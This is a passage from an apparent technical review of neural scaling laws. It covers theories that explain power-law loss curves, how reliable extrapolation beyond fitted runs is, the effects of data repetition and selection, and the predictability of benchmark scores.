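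Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of 1s. They set a to 0.4, so the theory predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped quickly, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

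In the Pythia models, which are trained on real language, the loss on some tokens drops abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta. They also sorted predictions into clusters that might correspond to quanta, and tentatively found that the cluster frequencies fit the exponent measured for language models.

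The theory's predicted link between the two exponents is a harder test, and published measurements contradict the prediction. The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs, the parameter exponent is 0.348. The theory then predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger exponent for data than for parameters. Assuming that rarer skills take up more parameters than common ones might repair the theory, because it lowers the predicted parameter exponent. But this adds a constant to fit, so comparing the two exponents would no longer test the theory.

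### The spectrum of features

Another explanation replaces separate skills with continuous features. A computer represents an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers, many of which are correlated. Statisticians can recombine these numbers into uncorrelated directions and rank the directions by how much the data vary along each one. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, and the ranked list of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum.

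Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens if the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Roughly speaking, a model with N adjustable features captures the N largest directions and misses the rest. What it misses is

Σ i^(−(1+α)) over all i > N, which is about N^(−α)/α

so its error follows a power law with exponent α. Limited data has the same effect, because D examples can reveal at most about D directions, and the exponent is again α. This prediction of equal exponents does better than the one from skill frequencies. The two refitted Chinchilla exponents differ by less than one standard error.

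Training also produces a mixture of exponentials. In a linear model, gradient descent (which adjusts the parameters step by step) shrinks the error along each direction exponentially, at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues were similar, the total error would fall exponentially with the number of steps. When the eigenvalues follow a power law, Novikov finds that the total error falls as a power law in the number of steps.

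Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, checked whether real data have such spectra. In a set of small colour photographs and in text from Wikipedia, the eigenvalues followed a power law from about the tenth onwards for a few orders of magnitude, with no gap separating important directions from noise. Passing the photographs through a random linear transformation added no useful directions, but adding a simple nonlinear step, as in a neural network, extended the power law further.

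Their model also predicts that the power law breaks down and the error plateaus if either the parameters or the training examples outnumber the underlying features that generate the data. When they wrote, nobody had seen this plateau in language models, and they did not know how many underlying features language has.

The derivations assume that the model learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, but language models also learn the features themselves. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed-feature theories therefore offer limited guidance on how language models scale with data.

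### The dimension of the data

The oldest of these explanations of neural scaling is geometric. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that the correct output varies smoothly with d independent quantities. These are the coordinates of a manifold, a curved surface that may have many dimensions. An image has thousands of pixel values, but far fewer quantities may be enough to describe the differences between images that matter for the task.

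In this account, a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N cells and fits a simple function in each. The steps are:

- In d dimensions, N equal cells each have a width proportional to N^(−1/d).
- If the network fits a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve within a cell, the approximation is off by an amount proportional to the width squared.
- The usual loss functions grow as the square of that deviation when it is small, and so as the fourth power of the width.
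- The reducible loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), so the exponent α is about 4/d.

Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters, which is 4 times if d = 8 and about 1,000 times if d = 40. In high dimensions, even a huge increase in the number of cells makes each one only slightly narrower.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and the estimates closely matched 4/α. They also predicted an exception for targets that are sums of unrelated functions. A network can learn each function separately, so the exponent should depend only on the most complex one. The prediction held for a target that combined a three-input function with a six-input one.

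The theory fits language much less well. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. They point out that the theory gives only a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, because the target may have a simpler structure than its dimension suggests. The measurements satisfy this bound, but it is too loose to provide a cost estimate. The gap widens if the fit includes a floor on the loss, since an exponent of 0.348 would imply a dimension of about 11. Estimates of dimension are also unreliable above about 20, and Sharma and Kaplan measured only about 7 within a single passage of text.

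Bahri and colleagues connect the geometric account to the spectral one. For a smooth function on a d-dimensional manifold, the eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on 1/d, so the dimension may set the spectrum. Their experiments on image classifiers partly support this. Merging categories into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot, as expected if the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. But the exact relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard image collections than on artificial data.

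### When exponential rates are possible

Mathematicians have worked out when to expect exponential learning curves. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) considers a learner that has to answer a question such as "is this a cat?" after seeing n correctly labelled examples. The learner is given a class of possible rules, one of which is always right. The paper proves that the best guaranteed learning curve for any class is one of three kinds: exponential, linear (the error falls as 1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

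How fast error falls depends on the set of rules the learner chooses from. If the set is finite, a wrong rule that errs on a fraction ε of cases fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the error falls exponentially. If the rule is a cut-off on a line, such as a minimum height, and the examples are spread evenly, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of it, and with it the error, shrinks only as 1/n. If the rule can give each of infinitely many items any label, as in Hutter's table, no rate is guaranteed, because ever rarer items can make the error fall arbitrarily slowly.

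Earlier theory bounded the error on the worst possible data distribution. That distribution could differ at each n, so the bound didn't describe any single learning curve. Bousquet fixes the distribution and follows one curve as n grows. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) analyses learners that choose a rule with the fewest errors on the training examples, and finds one more possible rate, log(n)/n. It also proves that no algorithm can guarantee that error falls faster than exponentially. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends Bousquet's three-way result to questions with any fixed number of possible answers.

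The theorem doesn't rule out the exponents measured in neural networks. Error can fall as n^(−0.37), for example, in a class with no guaranteed rate, where the speed depends on the particular distribution. Even when the theorem guarantees an exponential rate, it doesn't specify when the rapid fall begins. If the rarest item appears once in a trillion examples, a learner could follow a power law for its first trillion examples without contradicting the theorem.

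More importantly, a language model has to estimate probabilities instead of learning a single correct answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. If you guess the more likely side from the majority of flips so far, your chance of being wrong falls exponentially, from 8% after 11 flips to about 0.001% after 101. Estimating the probability of heads is slower. The excess loss, measured as for a language model, falls only in proportion to 1/n after n flips, so it shrinks about ninefold between 11 and 101 flips.

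Hutter calls exponential decay an artefact of noise-free labels and all-or-nothing scoring. The universal-learning results cover only the number of examples, so they do not directly show how error depends on model size or compute. They do suggest that error on a benchmark of questions with definite answers need not follow the same curve as the loss.

### Power laws from data without power laws

The explanations based on skill frequencies and on spectra both attribute the power law in the loss to a power law already in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one by training small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on data without one.

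The transformer had to predict the next point in random walks on a random network of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others. The possible steps from each point were equally likely, all points came up about equally often, and correlations along a walk died out exponentially. The loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fit had 7 times the mean squared error of the best power-law fit when model size varied, and 24 times when the amount of data varied.

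This is hard to reconcile with the view that power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. If the skills are the individual steps of the walk, their frequencies are nearly equal, so the quantization model gives no reason to expect a power law. Maloney and colleagues had stated that purely random, unstructured data does not show the scaling behaviour seen in language models. The geometric account also has trouble explaining the result, because arbitrary labels for points in a random network don't lie on any obvious manifold.

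Defenders can answer that some power laws need no special explanation. Bahri and colleagues distinguish the regime described above, where the model is still resolving finer detail, from a "variance-limited" regime. In the second regime, the remaining error comes from random variation between samples and falls as 1/D whatever the data look like. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls all power laws with an exponent of 1 trivial. On this view, theories of scaling only have to explain the much smaller exponents found with real language data.

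The answer works for the parameter exponent of 1.03, at least numerically, but not for the data exponent of 0.75. Counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1, and the measured value varied by only about 0.014 between model sizes. On a smaller network of about 1,000 points, both exponents were below 0.7. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest another possibility, that power laws form in the model's internal activations during training even if the data contain none. This would rescue the spectral account, but they did not test it.

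They also made the data gradually more like language, starting with text in which each token depended only on the one before it, then using text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real web pages. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for the simplest text, 0.55 and 0.50 for the generated text, and 0.50 for the web pages. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about twice as many parameters for the simplest text and four times as many for the web pages. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

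So the loss can follow a power law without power-law structure in the data, but richer structure seems to make the curve shallower and increase the resources needed for further gains. The skill-frequency and spectral theories may still be right about language but wrong as general explanations.

### Predicting an exponent in advance

Most of these theories derive the loss exponent from another unknown number, such as how fast skill frequencies fall off, how fast the spectrum decays or how many dimensions the data have. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) leaves open what controls the spectral exponents. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from word frequencies, through the growth of vocabulary and entropy with text length, but leaves the numerical values of the exponents to a more comprehensive theory.

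Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to a real prediction. They propose that more training data lets a model use words further back in the text. The correlation between two tokens a distance n apart is proportional to n^(−r). Random noise in a correlation estimated from D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the noise, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2r)).

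Longer context makes the next token more predictable. If the remaining uncertainty falls as distance^(−h), combining the two relations gives a data exponent of h/(2r). Both h and r are properties of the text, so predicting the exponent doesn't require fitting any constant to the curve of loss against data. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so that the limit on distance accounts for most of the remaining error.

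For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-generated stories, they measured h = 0.325 and r = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable distance then takes about 3.4 times the data and lowers the loss by about 20%. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Small models trained from scratch on different amounts of each text had loss curves consistent with these predictions.

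The achievement is considerable, but the theory can't yet usefully estimate the cost of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The Wikipedia exponent is uncertain by 0.025 either way, so halving the loss could take anywhere from about 65 to 390 times the data. The tests effectively set the floor on the loss to zero, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's. The tests also reached back only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. The theory covers training limited by data and has no exponent for model size or compute.

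No theory can yet predict a frontier model's scaling exponent, so a laboratory that wants to know what its next model will cost has to measure how error falls with scale in smaller models and extrapolate.

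## Predictions tested beyond the fitted range

A laboratory's next model usually takes far more compute than the runs used to fit its scaling curve, so predicting the model's performance means extrapolating the curve beyond the data. Formulas that agree within the range of the data can diverge outside it, so a close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

### Four formulas that agree over a tenfold range

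Suppose a laboratory has trained compute-optimal models at budgets from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, and their losses fall from 2.31 to 2.14, exactly on the Chinchilla curve as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. A logarithmic curve or a power law without a floor, drawn through the two end points, would differ from the true curve by less than the measurement noise. So would an exponential with a floor, which has a third constant and can pass through the middle point as well.

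The table extends the four curves to 100 and 10,000 times the compute of the largest run.

| Formula | Loss at 10^24 FLOP (100×) | Loss at 10^26 FLOP (10,000×) | Compute for a loss of 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, floor of 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | out of reach |
| Power law, floor of 1.82 (the true curve) | 1.96 | 1.88 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power law, no floor | 1.85 | 1.59 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
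| Logarithmic | 1.81 | 1.48 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

A planner who wants a loss of 1.90 would budget for about 30 times the largest run under the logarithmic curve and about 2,100 times under the true one. The planner would conclude from the exponential curve that 1.90 is out of reach.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to measure smaller models. At 10^19 FLOP the true loss is 2.93, while the other three formulas give 2.67, 2.63 and 2.38. A single run with a thousandth of the largest run's compute would therefore show that all three are wrong. It would not determine the floor, though, because power laws with somewhat different floors would still fit.

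### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It then fitted a power law with a floor to these losses and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

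*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* points out that the smallest model on OpenAI's chart used about one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted runs therefore spanned about six orders of magnitude, and the forecast extended that range by a factor of 10,000. This is much safer than extending a tenfold range by the same factor, as in the table.

The result is better evidence for a power law with a floor than any fit to existing data, because the prediction could have failed. When extrapolated equally far, the rival formulas in the table miss the true loss by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, and an error of that size would have been obvious. But this is one forecast by one company, which might not have publicised a failure. OpenAI also published neither the fitted constants nor GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders can't convert the small remaining error into an error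 in cost. And since every run used the same methods, the forecast tested only the effect of scaling them up and could not have predicted the effect of better methods.

### Choosing a formula by its predictions

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that researchers should set aside their largest runs, fit the rest, and choose the formula and constants that best predict the runs they set aside. Most researchers choose the ones that best fit all their runs.

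The power law that best fits existing results may not best predict results at larger scale. In one test, an image model was trained on up to 500 million examples. Power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted its error rate almost equally well when their floor and scale were adjusted to match. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 best predicted the results at 1 to 2 billion examples. Halving the error above the floor takes 18 times as many examples with an exponent of 0.24 and fewer than 6 times as many with 0.40, so the usual procedure of choosing the best fit would have overstated the data needed about threefold.

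The team also proposed a new formula:

(L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = b·x^(−c)

Here L is the error, E is its floor, L₀ is the error from random guessing, x is the amount of data, and a, b and c are constants to fit. When x is small, the error stays close to L₀, so the curve starts flat. As x grows, the curve turns into an ordinary power law with a floor. If a is zero, the curve is a power law with a floor for all x.

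Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this formula by fitting it to the lower half of each curve and predicting the upper half, which is only a doubling. It gave the best predictions on more than 70% of 72 image-classification tasks, where many curves include a flat start. For five language models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, it had no clear advantage over the ordinary power law with a floor. Both predicted the held-out losses to within about 0.2%, while a power law without a floor was off by 1.5% to 2.3%, so the floor matters even over this short range.

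### Power laws with breaks

Some curves change slope partway, and a few even go up before they come down. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

In this formula, y is the error or score, x is the resource that grows, a is the floor, b is the scale, and c₀ is the first exponent. The product has one factor for each break. Break i happens around x = dᵢ, and a small fᵢ makes it sharp. Its factor is close to 1 when x is well below dᵢ, but approaches (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) when x is well above dᵢ, which adds cᵢ to the exponent. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor.

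On the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released, the broken power law made the best predictions on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks. The runners-up were best on 14% and 10%. Each break adds three constants, and with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so these predictions are stronger evidence for it than a close fit would be.

The broken power law has a much smaller advantage in predicting loss. On the same five language models, its predictions were off by 0.04% to 0.10%, compared with 0.03% to 0.17% for the ordinary power law with a floor. Breaks seem to matter mainly for scores on particular tasks.

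Nobody can fit a break in a scaling curve before it begins to show in the data. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they repeated the test on simulated data without noise, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many runs, they still needed points at 415 examples or more.

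This follows from the formula. Take a sharp break with f = 0.1 that adds 1 to the exponent. At half the break's position, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, and the break lowers the error above the floor by 0.01%. At ten times the break's position, that error is a tenth of what it would have been without the break. Someone with data only up to the halfway point would have to detect the 0.01% deviation to foresee the tenfold improvement. A break that lowered the exponent would be just as hard to detect, and would make further progress much more expensive.

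*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same team, extends the formula so that model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can all vary together. The position of a break in one input can depend on the others, so a larger model can reach a break after less training. Other terms represent bottlenecks, where one scarce resource limits performance however plentiful the rest are, and overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and gets worse on new text.

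The unified formula predicted best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Simplified versions of it predicted best on the rest, and neither the Chinchilla formula nor its variant for repeated data was best on any task. The simplified versions can approximate the same curves as the full formula, so the full formula's advantage over them must come from its built-in assumptions about the curve's shape rather than from greater flexibility.

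In one of the language tests, which used the original Chinchilla runs, the Chinchilla formula's predictions of loss were off by 1.7% and the unified formula's by 0.4%. On the refitted curve at 10^21 FLOP, errors of that size correspond to about 60% and 10% more compute. The unified formula is therefore more useful for planning a budget, but like its predecessor, it could extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted points lay close to the break.

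### Where the laws of 2020 had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their compute law would eventually conflict with their data law, and their constants show where. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Their law for efficient training is

L = (3.1 × 10^8/C)^0.050

and such training uses about 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens. Their data law, L = (5.4 × 10^13/D)^0.095, gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with D tokens.

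Putting the first amount of data into the data law gives a lower limit on the loss at each compute budget. The loss predicted by the compute law reaches this limit at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, where both are 1.67. At 10^6 petaflop/s-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33, which is below the data law's limit of 1.49, so at least one of the two laws must have failed by then.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the constants because the two lines have similar slopes. The paper also describes faster training with larger batches, which uses about 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens. Using that token count instead moves the crossing to about 10^5 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.5.

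The crossing also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the recommended split in 2022, and the difference between the old and new rules grows with scale. For 10,000 times the compute, the old rule implies a model about 830 times larger trained on 12 times the data, while the new one implies 100 times as much of each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the old rule had encouraged developers to build very large models such as GPT-3. Other teams have since replicated the new rule, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the quality of the data.

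The two teams' loss curves have similar slopes in the range most experiments cover, so comparing them there would not have revealed the problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that they diverge strongly below about 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22. Developers who trusted the 2020 curve because it predicted losses well could still have trained models of the wrong size.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective Frontiers* that the two recommendations don't contradict each other. In their theory, each is the best way to split compute under a different bottleneck, such as the size of the model or the amount of data it has seen. If they are right, a rule for splitting compute can be correct for the small runs and wrong for the large one because the bottleneck has changed.

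### When the new text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. A developer who runs out of text can reuse it, but the model learns less from each repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this decline in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value with each repetition. Adding up the value of all the repetitions gives approximately

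D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and they estimated it at about 15. D′ then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula, with a similar adjustment for models that are too large for their data.

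Four passes over the text are worth 3.7 times the unique text, so almost nothing is lost. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and 61 passes 15.7 times, but no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 16 times the data removes 64% of the loss due to limited data, so repetition can never remove the other 36%. This exponential is unfavourable because the value of further training decays while each pass uses as much compute as the last.

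Large runs agreed with the law when data was repeated only a few times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also used the law to choose the size of a model for 25 billion unique tokens. The resulting model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended and reached a lower loss. But the law badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes, some of which got worse midway through training.

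Newer experiments suggest that the law is wrong about heavy repetition in general. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, the model that saw its text repeatedly ended up worse than one that saw it once. The formula for D′ can't represent this, because it never gives repetition a negative value. Chai and Xiong added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. This reduced the fit's typical error from 13% to 3%.

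The two studies also disagree about how quickly repeated text loses value. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones after about 25 passes, whatever the size of the model or the amount of training. Chai and Xiong found that this happens after about 5 passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about 10 at 300. With the amount of unique text fixed, they found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

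For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, using more compute than this raises the loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and passes. Different training methods might prevent this, and Muennighoff and colleagues expected measures against overfitting to do so. Even so, a compute curve fitted to runs on new text can't be relied on to estimate cost once the new text runs out.

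### Benchmark scores

Developers and their customers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so researchers also try to extrapolate scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. These scores are harder to predict than loss. One reason, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

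*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow a simple law on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could also change the type of curve. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one team's models rose and fell, while those of another team's models followed a clean trend. The teams used different models and question formats, and one gave fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even change which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

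Researchers at Apple came to a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is close to 1 − Q, so the formula implies the error rate eventually falls as a power law in compute. At lower scores, the formula can produce the S-shaped curves that are common on benchmarks.

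One study trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. It fitted its formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps add up.

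The two studies mostly answer different questions. Lourie and colleagues asked how often a simple relation between loss and score appears in a broad set of tasks, across different training datasets and teams. Krajewski and colleagues asked how well a developer can forecast popular benchmarks while keeping almost everything else constant. For the forecasts above, they used one data mixture and 20 training tokens per parameter, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes many of the flat and noisy stretches that make curves look irregular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also stresses the importance of the data, citing evidence that loss tracks ability closely across changes in scale and model design if the training data stay the same.

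OpenAI had already used a similar formula to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another test, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had scored worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

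### When to trust an extrapolation

No test of past data can rule out a sharp break further on. A forecast is more credible if it meets these conditions:

- The fitted runs span at least as many orders of magnitude as the forecast reaches beyond them. OpenAI's did, with about six orders of data for a reach of four.
- The formula has already predicted the largest available runs from smaller ones. The analyst can then add the large runs back and refit before making the real forecast.
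- The planned model uses the same data mixture and training methods as the small ones, with settings such as the learning rate tuned for each size.
- The developer has enough new text for the planned run, or has measured the effect of repetition on models with a similar number of parameters per unique token.
- If the forecast is for a benchmark, the small models already score clearly above chance and cover a wide range of losses. Lourie and colleagues found one task that seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar.
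- The forecast is a range, as Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend, and covers every formula that predicts the hidden runs about equally well. Most methods give only a single curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes.

A loss forecast that is accurate enough to check whether a large training run is going to plan may be far too rough to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 1% error in the predicted loss is equivalent to an error of about 22% in compute at 10^20 FLOP, but more than a factor of two at 10^24, where the curve is flatter.

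## Other ways to spend compute: choosing data, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

The scaling laws described so far assume that a developer trains on text with little selection and that the model answers each question once. Developers can also spend compute on choosing better training examples, letting the model try a problem many times, or training it by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each has its own scaling curve, and some are exponential over part of their range.

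### Choosing the training examples

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that error can fall exponentially with the number of training examples if the developer keeps the right ones. The theory concerns a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a boundary they fall on. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to learn the teacher's boundary from n of these examples. Without selection, the student's error is proportional to 1/n.

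A rough calculation shows why selection changes the curve. Suppose the student is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, those that lie between its own boundary and the teacher's. Only these inputs can correct it, so a random example helps with probability ε. If a helpful example removes a share c of the error, a random example lowers the error by c·ε² on average, which gives ε ≈ 1/(cn) after n examples. If every example is helpful, each one lowers the error by c·ε, and ε shrinks as e^(−cn). Sorscher and colleagues found the same contrast in how much information each new example adds. The amount falls toward zero for random examples but levels off at 1 nat per example under ideal selection.

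The error falls exponentially with the number of examples the student trains on, but the developer has to collect many more. When ε is small, finding one helpful example takes about 1/ε candidates, so halving the error still requires roughly doubling the pool. With ideal selection, the power law applies to collecting and ranking examples instead of training on them, which saves compute if ranking an example takes much less than training on it. But the developer has to keep a smaller fraction of the pool as it grows. If the fraction stays constant, the error falls exponentially at first and then goes back to falling as 1/n.

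Selection also requires a good ranking. In the theory, a briefly trained perceptron ranks the examples by their distance from its own boundary, and the developer keeps the closest, which are the hardest. If that boundary is 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, because many of the examples that look hard are not close to the teacher's boundary. At 20° the minimum is 46%. Once the developer reaches the minimum, the training set has to grow in proportion to the pool, and the curve becomes a power law again. Selection still shrinks the training set by a constant factor, about four at 10° and two at 20°, but each further halving of the error requires the same proportional increase in data as it would without selection.

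Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. On three image datasets, error fell faster than a power law, at least when they started with plenty of data and discarded much of it. On photographs of house numbers, the predicted return to a power law appeared when the network that ranked the images had trained for 4 passes over the data, but not when it had trained for 40. The savings were much smaller on ImageNet, which is large and already carefully curated. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly there, and even the best needed about 80% of the images to match the accuracy of training on all of them.

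*Beyond neural scaling laws* therefore showed that a power law in dataset size is not inevitable, but it did not provide a way of ranking examples that was good enough to beat one at scale. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the best are generally unsuitable once they keep 30% of the data or less. An exponential curve requires keeping ever smaller fractions, so such methods could not beat the power law.

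### Data selection for language models

Developers of language models already save a lot of compute by discarding most of the web text they collect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Across more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, those trained on the selected documents needed 4.7 times less compute than those trained on unfiltered text to reach the same average accuracy on ten benchmarks. The saving ranged from 1.8 to 10.4 times depending on the benchmark. On 39 other benchmarks, however, the models trained on the selected documents did worse than models trained on a more general selection.

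A constant 4.7-fold saving lowers the whole compute curve but doesn't make it less steep. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, halving the loss takes 49 times the compute, so if the saving also applied to the loss, it would give a one-time gain of about two-fifths of a halving.

The saving may not stay constant as compute grows. The best share of documents to keep rose from the top 3% at 10^20 FLOP to the top 30% at 10^23. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, selection should instead get stricter as the pool grows, but their pool can grow without limit, while the supply of web text is nearly fixed. A developer with more compute soon runs out of the best documents and must either repeat them or accept worse ones.

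Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far this trend goes. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and separately applied five standard filters, each of which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of various sizes for many passes over the raw text and each filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words they had shuffled into random order, presumably because words on the same topic still appeared together.

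Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples to estimate how much compute it would take for raw text to beat filtered text with a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They got about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since the pool is 24,000 times bigger than their largest sample of 10 billion tokens, and it covers only one of the five filters. If the estimate is roughly right, filtering will remain worthwhile for years, though its advantage will slowly shrink. None of these experiments showed anything like an exponential fall in loss.

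### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Developers can also spend the compute after training, by letting a model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k

which is exponential decay, as for the items in Hutter's lookup table. Halving the chance of failure takes about 7 attempts if p is 10% and about 690 if p is 0.1%.

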